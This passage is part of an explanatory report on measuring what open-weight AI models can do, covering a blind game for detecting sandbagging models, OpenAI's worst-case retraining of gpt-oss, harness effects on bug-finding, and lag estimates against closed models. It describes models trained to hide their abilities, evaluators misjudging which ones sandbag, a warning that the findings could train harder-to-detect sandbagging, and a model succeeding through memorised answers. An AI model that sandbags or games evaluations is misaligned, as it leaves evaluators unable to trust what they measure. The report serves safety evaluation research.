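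Better knowledge of how models underperform will help evaluators, but *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) warns that a bad actor could use the same knowledge to train sandbagging that resists elicitation.

### A blind test

The researchers in these experiments knew that their models were hiding something. AISI, with Anthropic and the research group FAR.AI, ran a game in which the evaluators did not know whether a given model was. In the final round, Taylor and colleagues had a red team prepare five models, two that sandbagged and three that were honest. Some models also had odd but harmless habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives. A blue team of three or four people had to work out which models were sandbagging.

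In the first phase, the blue team spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining the models' internal activity. It classified one of the five models correctly, fewer than expected from guessing. The team was confident that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was one of the two sandbaggers. Cedar imitated a smaller model, so its mistakes looked like a weak model's ordinary mistakes. The team also suspected Yew, which was a copy of the small reference model the team already trusted, padded to look larger.

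In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. It classified only two of the five correctly, catching Cedar and clearing one of the honest models. It ran out of time before it could try training on the hacking exercises, the only task on which the other sandbagger, Oak, underperformed. When the researchers tried this after the game, training on one demonstration raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points.

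Training on a single correct demonstration of the tested task fully restored both sandbaggers' performance, but it was a less reliable way to identify them because it sometimes improved honest models too. One honest model gained 10 points on a set of science questions, which kept the blue team suspicious of it. Oak's gain was far larger than the 13 points its password unlocked, so training seems to have added some skill as well as removing the sandbagging.

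This ambiguity matters less for estimating the most a model can do than for catching a dishonest one. If outsiders can also train the model, evaluators need to know how well it performs after training, whether or not it was hiding the ability beforehand. But they have to train it on the task they want to measure. Demonstrations of other tasks worked on Cedar, which underperformed broadly, but not against selective sandbagging like Oak's.

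One-demonstration training worked, which is encouraging, but the evidence is limited. Both sandbaggers in the final round came from the same original model, and Taylor and colleagues caution that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that sandbag of their own accord. With only ten models over two rounds and a single blue team, they could not estimate how often the method would work.

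### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

OpenAI used this kind of elicitation when deciding whether to publish the weights of gpt-oss-120b. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) retrained the model to be as capable as possible at dangerous tasks in biology and cybersecurity. They simulated an attacker with strong technical skills, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They trained the model to stop refusing harmful requests, then used reinforcement learning to improve its skills, giving it a web browser for biology and a practice computer for security exercises.

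OpenAI compared the retrained gpt-oss with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with its own closed model, o3. It had already judged o3 to be below "High", the level in its safety framework at which a model significantly increases existing routes to severe harm. In biology, that means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. If the retrained gpt-oss stayed below o3, it should also be below High.

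In biology, retraining produced large gains on many tests, partly because the model no longer refused to answer. On OpenAI's four benchmarks, the retrained model scored one point above o3 on one and below o3 on the other three. On four tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser. It remained worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols.

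In cybersecurity, the gains were small. The improvement on professional-level capture-the-flag exercises was within the margin of error, and the model did not overtake o3. In simulated networks, every model scored zero unless it received hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management and difficulty using tools, and gpt-oss had already been trained extensively in those areas. Wallace and colleagues tried several other techniques, none of which added more than four points. They also estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per problem to solve 75 per cent of the professional exercises, which would be practical mainly where failures go unnoticed.

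Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities available from open models but would not significantly advance the frontier, and this contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it. The red team was strong, since few outsiders have OpenAI's training methods or staff. But OpenAI was judging its own product, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may not have reached the model's maximum capability. They also did not retrain the other open models they compared it with, which probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to those models than it was.

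A better-funded outsider could still go further. The training data were fairly small and had gaps, including no examples of real, previously unknown software flaws. The harness was basic, and Wallace and colleagues cite studies in which systems that divide work among several agents did better. An outsider could also combine gpt-oss with other models, or continue its early training on biological material that OpenAI had filtered out. Some evidence suggests that this extra biological training would not give quick gains. OpenAI's o4-mini had similar general ability without the same reduction in biological data, yet it scored about the same as gpt-oss on biology after similar training to stop refusals. An outsider also has more time and can use methods developed since OpenAI ran the study.

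### What an elicited ceiling assumes

An evaluation's proxy tasks have to match the real bottlenecks. Most of the gpt-oss biology tests were harmless stand-ins for difficult steps in making a weapon, but a model could do badly on them and still help with some other step.

The red team must also have at least as much skill, money and time as the attackers it simulates. A budget in the millions may be enough to simulate a criminal group but not a government.

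Evaluators who use training must be able to demonstrate or recognise the model's best work. Clymer notes that AI agents in one set of research tasks checked their scores about eight times as often as the human participants, so a model trained to copy the humans might do worse than one left to find its own approach. If a model becomes better than its graders, they may not notice when it underperforms. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) notes that evaluators using methods meant for tasks without known correct answers have nothing to check the results against, so a failure may go unnoticed until it causes serious harm.

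The training tasks also have to be similar enough to the test tasks. Clymer gives the example of ten dangerous tasks split at random, five for training and five for testing. If the model sandbags only on collusion with other AI systems, and collusion falls in the test half, the training won't correct the sandbagging. A random split would solve this with a large number of tasks, but evaluators rarely have that many.

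Even with suitable tasks, training may not remove all underperformance. If a model sandbags only rarely, correcting it barely improves the training score, so the behaviour may survive, which is serious when a single success would be dangerous. Some abilities may also be hard to bring out by training because training did not directly produce them. Clymer gives the example of a future model that can learn on the job for a month. Developers could not train this ability directly, but it might emerge from practice on shorter tasks.

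Most of the evidence that elicitation works comes from models that researchers made to underperform, and natural sandbagging might have a different mechanism. Greenblatt and colleagues tested one part of this concern with small models. They could still unlock models that had learned to hide their ability from the start of training, but this took two to four times as much data as unlocking models locked afterwards. These experiments also test only whether elicitation recovers performance that researchers have already seen, so they cannot show how much it would miss if a model had an ability that nobody had yet observed.

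## How public parts combine into a stronger system

The published weights of gpt-oss are fixed, but other people keep releasing software, data and models that a user can combine with them. A user can build a stronger system from an open-weight model in five main ways: improving the harness, training the model further, distilling from a stronger model, combining several models, and using more computation when the system runs. A test of the model alone can miss the gains from any of these.

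On a long task, the model does only part of the work. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a loop. At each step, the harness selects what to show the model, carries out the action the model proposes, checks the result and selects what to keep. The model has no information from earlier steps unless the harness supplies it again.

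Suppose a task has 20 steps and a model gets each one right 90 per cent of the time. It completes the whole task in 12 per cent of attempts (0.9^20). If the same model runs in a harness that detects failed steps and allows one retry of each, it gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and completes the task in 82 per cent of attempts. This assumes that the check is perfect, errors are independent and failures do no lasting damage, so the gain from a real harness would be smaller.

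### A better harness

Some published results suggest that the harness matters more than the model. Zhang and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9 per cent of SWE-bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks, in a standard harness and 55.4 per cent in Anthropic's Claude Code. Six leading models scored within 4.9 points of each other in the standard harness.

Most such comparisons use a single run of each pairing, and scores vary between identical runs. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) ran seven models in three widely used harnesses and repeated many of the runs. No harness was consistently best. On the larger of its two main task sets, the study could bound eight of the twelve differences between harnesses within 5 points. A few pairings did differ. OpenCode, an open-source harness, trailed the other two by 8 to 9 points with one model and led one of them by 14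 points with another. The cost of running a model differed between harnesses by less than 10 per cent in some cases and by a factor of three to four in another.

*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) also finds that the model matters more than the harness. After adjusting for benchmark difficulty, the gap between the best and worst models was 5.2 times the gap between the best and worst harnesses.

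A harness that contains knowledge of the task may add much more than a general-purpose one. Semgrep, a company that sells code-scanning software, tested this on a common web flaw in which an application fails to check whether a user is allowed to see the data requested. The scores below, from Semgrep's *We have Mythos at Home* (2026), combine the share of reports that were correct with the share of real flaws found.

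| Model | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Semgrep's own | 61% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Semgrep's own | 53% |
| GLM-5.2 (open weights) | Simple harness and prompt | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Code | 37% |
| Claude Opus 4.8/4.7 | Claude Code | 28% |
| GPT-5.5 | Probably OpenAI's Codex | 20% |

GLM-5.2's lead of 39 to 37 per cent comes from one run on one dataset, so it is weak evidence that GLM-5.2 is better than Opus 4.6. (Semgrep's text also gives 32 per cent for Claude Code.) The differences between harnesses are larger, at 41 points for GPT-5.5 and about 25 for Opus 4.8. The scores of the five open-weight models that Semgrep ran in the same simple harness spanned 22 points.

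Semgrep's harness uses conventional software to list the addresses at which an application accepts requests, then sends the model to each one. Semgrep's *3.5x more true positives* (2026) reports that models working alone missed up to 90 per cent of these addresses. Its *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* (2026) describes a later test in which GPT-5.6 Sol found 6.5 times as many of the known flaws in its best harness as in its worst. Semgrep has an obvious interest in these results. An outsider who could not buy its harness would have to build a similar one.

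In *How harnesses and post-training close the open-weight bug-finding gap*, Vincenzo Iozzo compared open-weight models with Anthropic's Opus at finding bugs. Iozzo found that the open models trailed on harder targets, but that a good harness closed most of the gap. If that is right, a test that gives every model the same plain harness will make open-weight models look further behind than they are in practice.

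The harness may matter less as models improve. PentesterLab (2026) describes a company that is removing detailed instructions from its harness because current models can do more of the reasoning themselves. *Harness-Bench* (2026), which ran ten models in seven harnesses on 274 tasks, gives mixed evidence. Models with higher average scores varied less between harnesses on one measure of success, but there was little sign of this pattern in how often models earned full marks.

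A good harness takes skilled labour to build, but once its author publishes it, anyone can copy it for nothing.

### Further training and distillation

Retraining changes a model's weights and can improve it without a new design. GLM-5.1, the best open-weight model Iozzo tested, matched Opus across the board. It has the same base model as GLM-5 and differs in its later training. The developer did that training, so the result does not show what an outsider could afford. In OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss, retraining helped much more in biology than in cybersecurity.

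More training doesn't always help. In Semgrep's August test, GLM-5.3 found fewer of the known flaws than GLM-5.2 and made more mistakes. Training can also tie a model to one harness. Liu and Han cite a study in which models trained on the records of one harness lost up to 29 points when the researchers moved them to another. An evaluator who tested such a model only in the second harness would badly underestimate its capability.

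Distillation is further training of one model, the student, on the answers of a stronger model, the teacher. The developer pays once for the answers and the training, and the student then costs much less to run than the teacher. According to Semgrep's *Kimi K3's Code Security Results Look Competitive*, the student inherits much of the teacher's behaviour, and many open-weight models were allegedly distilled from frontier models.

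The effect of distillation is harder to measure. A clean test would compare the same student model before and after it learned from the teacher, but outsiders judging a model like Kimi K3 don't know what data it learned from or how well it would do without that data. One trial of one small model gives some evidence that distillation has limits. In APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026), a security researcher tried to run a public bug-finding workflow on a small distilled model. The model could not run it, so he used the much larger GLM-5.1, on its developer's machines. A larger student might have succeeded.

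### Several models and repeated attempts

Combining models helps most when they make different mistakes. In *Beyond Fable*, the security company SRLabs ran three models on two codebases and a fourth on only one of them. Together the models reported 53 categories of vulnerability, and only two of those categories appeared in all four models' results. SRLabs didn't confirm that each report was correct, so some of this variety may come from false alarms. Running every model also multiplies the computing bill and the number of reports to check.

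A single model's findings can also vary from run to run. In Semgrep's *Grounded or Gamed?*, some models made their extra discoveries in only one or two of five runs. If a model has a 20 per cent chance of finding a flaw in each run, there is a 67 per cent chance (1 − 0.8^5) that at least one of five independent runs will find it.

The computing required grows in proportion to the number of runs, but it can start very low. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) gave a simulated attacker eight hours of computing on one H100, a chip used in AI data centres, to improve an agent step by step. Without outside help, the agent's performance on a set of security exercises rose by more than 40 per cent from its starting level. An agent that first solved half the exercises, for example, would then solve more than 70 per cent.

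Extra attempts help only if someone can recognise the good ones. An exploit is fairly easy to check, because it either works on a test machine or fails. A report that some code looks dangerous is much harder to check, and more runs produce more wrong reports as well as more correct ones.

### AISLE's test on isolated code

In April 2026 these routes became part of a public argument about Claude Mythos Preview, a new Anthropic model. Anthropic released it first to a group of partners and open-source developers, so that they could secure important systems before similar models became widely available. As evidence of its ability, the company described several old flaws the model had found in well-known software. If cheap public models could find the same flaws, restricting Mythos would give defenders less extra time.

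AISLE, a company that sells an AI system for finding and fixing software flaws, tested this on two of Anthropic's examples. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort extracted the relevant function from each program and gave it to eight small or cheap models, most with open weights. Each model answered in a single call, without tools.

The first flaw was a 17-year-old memory error in the FreeBSD operating system. All eight models flagged it, including one that uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost $0.11 per million tokens. The second was a subtler 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system. Fort gave gpt-oss-120b an A+ for recovering the whole chain of reasoning and Kimi K2 an A− for recovering part of it. The other six received grades from B+ to F, and one of them, Qwen3 32B, classified the code as robust.

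Fort then gave the models details of FreeBSD's defences and asked how someone might exploit the first flaw. The models often gave plausible answers, but none found the method Mythos had used, and AISLE did not test whether the alternatives would work. Fort says the experiments do not show open models finding and exploiting the flaw from start to finish.

The eight detections became less impressive after a reader pointed out that one of the models also reported a flaw in the repaired code. AISLE then tested both versions again, running six models three times on each. The models flagged the faulty version in all 18 runs, but they also flagged the repaired version in 12 of 18. Three of them flagged both versions every time, so their answers did not distinguish the faulty code from the repaired code. Only gpt-oss-120b was right in all its runs.

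### Whether the isolation did the hard part

Critics objected that AISLE had removed most of the difficulty, since the hard part of finding a flaw is often knowing where to look. Mythos had started from whole programs, whereas AISLE gave its models the right function and, in some cases, a hint about what to consider.

Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) supports the objection. Semgrep gave five models the whole file containing each flaw and asked them to find the vulnerability, eight times per model. None found either flaw reliably, and Claude Opus 4.6 named the wrong function in all eight attempts on OpenBSD. Results improved greatly when Semgrep supplied only the faulty function. All three closed models then identified the FreeBSD flaw every time, though they did not always give the full mechanism.

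AISLE answers this objection by arguing that a harness can do the isolating. Fort's *System Over Model* describes nano-analyzer, a public program of about 1,700 lines that scans a codebase one file at a time. For each file, a cheap model writes a briefing, a second call looks for flaws, and several further rounds are meant to filter out weak findings. On the whole FreeBSD file, three open-weight models found the flaw in six of nine runs and wrongly flagged the repaired version in one of nine. On the isolated function, the same models had found the flaw every time but had raised four false alarms in nine runs. The harness therefore made the models less likely to find the flaw but made their reports more reliable.

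AISLE also scanned about 35,000 files of FreeBSD's core code. Hundreds of findings passed the automatic checks, and reviewers using AI coding assistants examined the best 30 to 40. Several were real bugs, and FreeBSD's maintainers had confirmed some of them by the time Fort wrote. The company spent less than $100 on model calls for all of this work, not counting the reviewers' time.

This reply is convincing for the FreeBSD flaw but less convincing for the harder cases. Fort reports no rediscovery of the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw and expects the program to miss many of the more complex flaws that AISLE's full product has found. The large scan also used a cheap closed model from OpenAI, so its results are more about models the public can rent than about models the public can download. Also, nano-analyzer looks for flaws but does not build exploits.

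The conclusion that the system matters more than the model also suits AISLE's business, since AISLE sells a multi-model system of this kind. But AISLE published its transcripts and program, so others could check its work. *System Over Model, Tested*, by clearbluejar, ran the program with two open-weight models on about 50 FreeBSD files. Both appeared to miss the flaw. When the researcher repeated the relevant steps, one model found it in all 17 further runs, and the other kept it in 11 out of 14. False alarms were a bigger problem. One scan produced 30 findings, and the only real defect among them was not the known flaw. An extra stage, in which the same model checked whether an attacker could reach the suspect code, cut the 30 findings to five. It also kept the known flaw in all five trials when the researcher supplied it separately. All the runs cost about $12, but someone who did not already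 know about the flaw would have had less reason to repeat a search that appeared to have failed.

In *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models*, another security company, Vidoc, tried five of Anthropic's examples with GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenCode. Its workflow had the model divide a file into pieces, then sent a separate agent to examine each one. Both models found the FreeBSD flaw and a flaw in Botan, a cryptography library, in all three runs. Both had only partial success on the flaws in FFmpeg, which processes video, and wolfSSL, which secures network connections. Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD flaw in all three runs, while GPT-5.4 never found it. The cost stayed below $30 per file.

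Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD flaw in none of eight attempts in Semgrep's whole-file test and in all three attempts in Vidoc's test. If the set-up made no difference, the chance of all three successes falling in Vidoc's test would be 1 in 165. The two companies graded answers differently, so the harness may not explain the whole gap. Vidoc also sells a security product, used closed models and did not try to reproduce Anthropic's full exploit. Its result is still a reason for caution about claims that a model lacks a capability, because someone who had seen only Semgrep's eight failures might have concluded that Opus 4.6 could not find this flaw.

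### Counting the combinations

People already assemble systems from public parts for ordinary work. *Open models open harnesses open security* describes a team whose closed coding agent refused to continue a security review. The team finished the review with an open harness and two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3.

Suppose 6 models, 5 harnesses and 4 training variants of each model are public, and each combination can run on 3 computing budgets. These make 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 = 360 systems. An evaluation team testing one a day would need almost a year. One new public harness would add 6 × 4 × 3 = 72 systems, or more than two months of testing. The count of 360 also excludes systems that use two models. Six models in four variants give 24 versions and 276 possible pairs, which would add 4,140 systems with the original 5 harnesses and 3 budgets.

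If every component always added the same amount, the team could skip most of this work. It would need 15 results, one for a starting system and one for each of the 14 alternative components, and could calculate the rest. Whether that works depends on how Zhang and colleagues' three sources of variation compare:

variance in scores = variance due to models + variance due to harnesses + variance due to their interaction

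The interaction term measures how much more a harness helps one model than another. When it is small, a few tests are enough to estimate how untested combinations will perform. Liu and Han's results suggest that it is often small for general-purpose harnesses, but OpenCode trailed with one model and led with another, which could not have been calculated from average effects. A sensible team would start with the strongest models and the harnesses built for the task. But a bounding adversary that has tried only a few combinations may do worse than outsiders who try many.

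A new harness can make an absence claim out of date even if the model hasn't changed. A claim that no system built from components public on 1 June can do a task may remain true of those components indefinitely. But people who rely on the claim in September usually want to know about the components public by then, and the test did not cover the 72 new systems.

The small open-weight model gpt-oss-20b improved in this way within a week. On 9 April 2026, AISLE reported that the model had flagged the repaired FreeBSD code as dangerous in all three runs, so an evaluator could fairly have said that it failed to tell the repaired code from the faulty version. With nano-analyzer, which AISLE published on 14 April, gpt-oss-20b passed the repaired code in all three runs and still caught the faulty version in two out of three. Clearbluejar's extra stage later cut the model's findings in a wider scan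 from 21 to four. None of these improvements required changing the weights.

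## Measuring how far public models trail the frontier

Nobody can retest hundreds of combinations every time a new component appears. A government can measure how long open-weight models usually take to match closed ones, instead of testing whether any public model has a capability yet. This *lag* runs from the date a closed model reaches a level of performance to the date an open-weight model matches it. Measuring it is a form of characterisation, so evaluators don't have to prove that nobody has built something better.

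### How to compute a lag

Evaluators score open-weight and closed models on the same tasks. They take an open model's score, find the earliest closed model that scored at least as high, and subtract the closed model's release date from the open model's. On a personal site, yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, writes this as

lag = D − T

where D is the open model's release date and T is the earliest date on which any closed model had reached its score.

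A useful example is the general index published by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. The index combines many benchmarks into one score.

| Open-weight model | Score | Earliest closed model at that level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 (7 April 2026) | 149.94 | GPT-5, 150.00 (7 August 2025) | 8 months |
| Kimi K2.6 (20 April 2026) | 151.60 | Gemini 3 Pro, 153.45 (18 November 2025) | 5 months |

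Kimi K2.6 scored less than two points higher than GLM-5.1, but its lag is three months shorter. The best closed score hardly changed between August and the middle of November 2025, so scoring even slightly above GPT-5 shortened an open model's lag by those three months.

The lag also depends on which closed model the evaluator picks. Claude Opus 4.5, released on 24 November 2025, scored 149.89, almost the same as GLM-5.1. Comparing those two would give a lag of 4.4 months, but closed models had already reached that level in August, so the rule uses the earliest closed model that matches the open model's score.

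The scores are uncertain too. The interval for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3. At the bottom, the model would be level with GPT-5 or slightly below it, and the lag would be more than eight months. At the top, it would be ahead of GPT-5.5, which came out three days later. The real uncertainty is probably smaller, because other models' intervals are lopsided in the same way (GPT-5's runs from 146.4 to 157.6), which suggests that they share much of the error. Still, giving the lag as "five months" without a range overstates its precision.

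A lag in months is also different from a gap in ability. On the index that yaroslavvb used, GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model at the time scored 60. If closed developers suddenly produce a much better model, the gap in ability grows immediately, but the measured lag stays the same until someone releases another open model.

Evaluators also have to decide which release date to use. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The later date matters for questions about misuse of downloaded models.

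### AISI's estimate for cyber capabilities

In July 2026, AISI published its first estimate of the lag in cyber capabilities. It tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, the open-weight models it thought most likely to lead in this area when they came out.

The main test used 70 narrow tasks, each measuring a specific skill such as finding a flaw in a website or working out what a compiled program does. Eighteen need only a technical background, 25 need one to three years of security experience, 19 need three to ten years, and eight need more than ten. AISI has a larger set of 96 tasks but used these 70 so it could compare results with those of older models. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

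At all four difficulty levels, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro was comparable to Opus 4.5, which was five months older. When AISI repeated the comparison on all 96 tasks with 50 million tokens per task, each open model still matched the same closed ones.

The lag was longer on The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated network attack. On average over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the cyber frontier even when it was new.

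Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, suggests that open models can look strong while generalising less well than closed ones. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which sells closed models. AISI is more cautious and treats the network result as weaker evidence, because AISI has far fewer ranges than narrow tasks. It also cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the security skill for the next step or because it loses track of a long plan. A better harness might fix the second problem without changing the model.

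Together, these results give AISI's headline figure of a 4 to 7 month lag, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The earlier figure comes from internal evaluations, so outsiders have less evidence for judging how much the gap has narrowed.

The open models were also cheaper. At advertised prices, a full-length run of the network attack cost about $85 with either Opus model, nearly twice as much as with GLM-5.2 and about 70 times as much as with DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI also compared costs on narrow tasks that both models in a pair always solved:

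| Pair | Closed model, cost per task | Open-weight model, cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 | $15.17 | $6.12 |
| Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | $12.50 | $0.28 |

AISI measured the lag by comparing models given the same number of attempts and the same token limit. An attacker is more likely to be limited by money. At these prices, running one task with Opus 4.5 costs as much as running about 45 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so the lag at equal cost would be shorter on tasks where retrying helps.

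AISI did not specially elicit the open models, so its study probably measured a slightly longer lag than the true one. If Iozzo is right that a good harness closes most of the gap in bug-finding, the overestimate could be large for that skill. The results also cover only cyber capabilities. The most important limit is that the closed models that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched all date from February 2026 or earlier. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 followed in April, with some of the largest jumps AISI had seen since it began testing in 2023, and AISI says its result does not predict whether open models will repeat them.

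### CAISI's common scale

CAISI, the American centre, tested GLM-5.2 in the same month and used a different method to compare it with other models. One difficulty in measuring a lag is that evaluators rarely have results for every model on every task, and an average over easy tasks means something different from an average over hard ones. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) handles this with item response theory, which psychologists developed to compare students who sit exams. It gives each model i an ability θ_i and each task j a difficulty δ_j, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

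p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_i − δ_j))

A computer then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the known results. Under this formula, the odds of success, p/(1 − p), equal e^(θ_i − δ_j). Raising a model's ability by the natural logarithm of 10, about 2.3, therefore multiplies its odds by ten on every task. CAISI scales its charts so that this increase equals 400 points. A model that solves a task half the time would solve it 76 per cent of the time if it were 200 points stronger, and 91 per cent if it were 400 points stronger.

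With a common scale, evaluators can place a model that took only some of the tests, though with less confidence. Kimi K3's position has a wider margin of error than other models' because UK AISI and CAISI had to estimate it from ExploitBench alone. The method also assumes that one number describes a model's ability, so a task that is hard for one model is hard for all of them. Jagged capabilities break this assumption, because two models with the same θ may be good at different things.

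CAISI found that GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities were similar to those of Opus 4.6, a lag of about four months. This agrees with AISI's result on narrow tasks. In overall ability across software, science, mathematics and security, GLM-5.2 was similar to GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

In software engineering, the measured gap depended heavily on the benchmark. Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2 stood between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on standard coding benchmarks, which would put it only about two months behind Anthropic's models. CAISI wrote its own benchmark, PortBench, in which models rewrite a program in another programming language, and kept it private so that no developer could train on it. GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than Opus 4.6 on PortBench, so it trailed by more than four months. It was 6 points behind GPT-5.5 on SWE-bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, and 36 points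 behind on PortBench. Part of that contrast may come from the kind of task, but it is what one would expect if GLM-5.2 had been trained on the public problems or others like them.

CAISI's report also shows how much small choices affect scores. A prompt that Z.ai recommends for mathematics problems raised scores on mathematics benchmarks by 5 to 10 per cent. An evaluator who didn't know about the prompt would have measured a longer lag.

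### Why the estimates differ

Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models have trailed the frontier in general ability by an average of four months since January 2026, or 8 points on its index. Its October 2025 estimate, listed in its *Open-weight models*, was three months. Its separate security index combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which test exploit-building. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on that index, matched the closed frontier's score from six to seven months earlier. Lyptus Research compared models by how long the hardest security tasks they can manage take a human. According to The Decoder, it found that open models trailed by about 5.7 months.

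| Source | Open-weight model | What the evaluators measured | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Narrow cyber tasks | 4 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attack | Just under 7 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber benchmarks | 4 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Overall ability | 6 |
| yaroslavvb | GLM-5.2 | Overall ability | 3.4 |
| The Decoder, on Lyptus | Several | Length of cyber tasks | 5.7 |
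| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cyber benchmarks | 6 to 7 |
| Epoch AI | Best models since January 2026 | Overall ability | 4 |

The table does not establish a trend, because Epoch and CAISI used different benchmarks. That difference could explain why the cyber lag looks longer for GLM-5.3 than for the older GLM-5.2. The two estimates of overall ability differ by almost a factor of two even for the same model, GLM-5.2. Epoch's four-month average is also shorter than the lag of either model in the worked example, so the average must depend on which releases Epoch includes and how it matches them.

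The choice of tasks probably explains most of the variation. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports Z.ai's own figures, which show no lag on CyberGym, where GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent and Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 83.8. On ExploitBench, however, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 per cent and Mythos 5 scored 78.0. CyberGym tests whether a model can crash a program using a known flaw. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) considers it essentially saturated, meaning that the best models are already near the highest achievable score. A saturated test makes the lag look short because the leading models have little room to score higher.

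Models may also have memorised answers. Irregular, a company that tests AI systems for security risks, planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that memorised code contributed to about 80 per cent of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Irregular has seen closed models do this too, so memorisation shortens the measured lag only if open models benefit from it more.

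The measured lag can also depend on the token limit, because a larger limit may help closed models more than open ones, or the reverse. In the Lyptus study, raising the limit from two million to ten million tokens increased the length of tasks GPT-5.3 Codex could complete from about three hours to more than ten. AISI's comparison did not change when AISI raised the limit, which makes its narrow-task result more convincing.

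The estimates share some of their data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Epoch AI built its cyber index partly from AISI's published scores on narrow tasks and network attacks, and both Epoch and CAISI use ExploitBench.

### What a lag can support

AISI treats the lag as preparation time, when defenders with access to the strongest closed models can fix weaknesses before attackers get similar capabilities without the same safeguards. Anthropic made Mythos Preview available to its partners on 7 April 2026. With a lag of 4 to 7 months, public models with similar capabilities would be expected between August and November. A hospital without access to the restricted model has less time to prepare, since it can't begin the same work in April.

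A second method gives a much later date, March 2027. Epoch AI estimates that Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend in cyber capabilities, with a 90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months. If open models follow that trend four months behind, they should take about 11 months to match Mythos Preview. The first forecast assumes that open developers catch up with a sudden jump as quickly as with steady progress, while the second assumes they take longer. Past lags don't show which assumption is right, because the open models in AISI's study had only matched closed models from before the jump. The shorter forecast seems to have been closer, at least for exploit-building. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic wrote in late September, in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, that comparable models "have now arrived".

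Planners should allow for a lag shorter than even the low end of the range. The estimates rest on a handful of releases, and one company's decision to publish a stronger model could cut the lag to a few weeks. A closed developer could also publish its own weights, which would end the wait immediately. Outsiders who retrain an existing open model or build a better harness for it may reach the level before any new model comes out. However, the estimates are biased toward short lags, because evaluators can only compute a lag for levels that open models have already reached. Capabilities that take years to spread are left out of the average until open models reach them.

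Lag estimates also provide no information about unpublished models, because both dates in the formula are release dates. A company may have had a capability in-house for months before the first release, and a government or criminal group with a privately trained model would not appear in the data.

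## How one capability reached public weights in 2026

The ability to build working exploits from start to finish without human help went from one restricted model to a publicly downloadable one in less than five months. People made predictions and denials on known dates during that time, so the case is a good test of how reliable absence claims were.

### The restricted model

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Fasano and colleagues call it the first AI model that could build sophisticated exploits on its own from start to finish. According to SC Media, it was also the first to complete both of AISI's simulated network attacks.

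Anthropic gave selected defenders access to the model through a programme called Project Glasswing, rather than putting the model on sale (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). Anthropic credits these defenders with finding more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. That figure overstates the protection gained, because finding a vulnerability protects nobody until maintainers write a fix and users install it.

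The US government briefly restricted exports of Mythos models, then lifted the restrictions after Anthropic added safeguards. Anthropic also sold Fable, a model in the same tier, with strict limits on cyber work. All these measures depended on the absence claim that nobody could get the same capability elsewhere.

### Forecasts and denials

SC Media reports that Anthropic expected many other companies to develop models of this class within 6 to 12 months. Counting from the announcement, that means between October 2026 and April 2027. The forecast was about companies in general and did not cover whether any of them would publish the weights.

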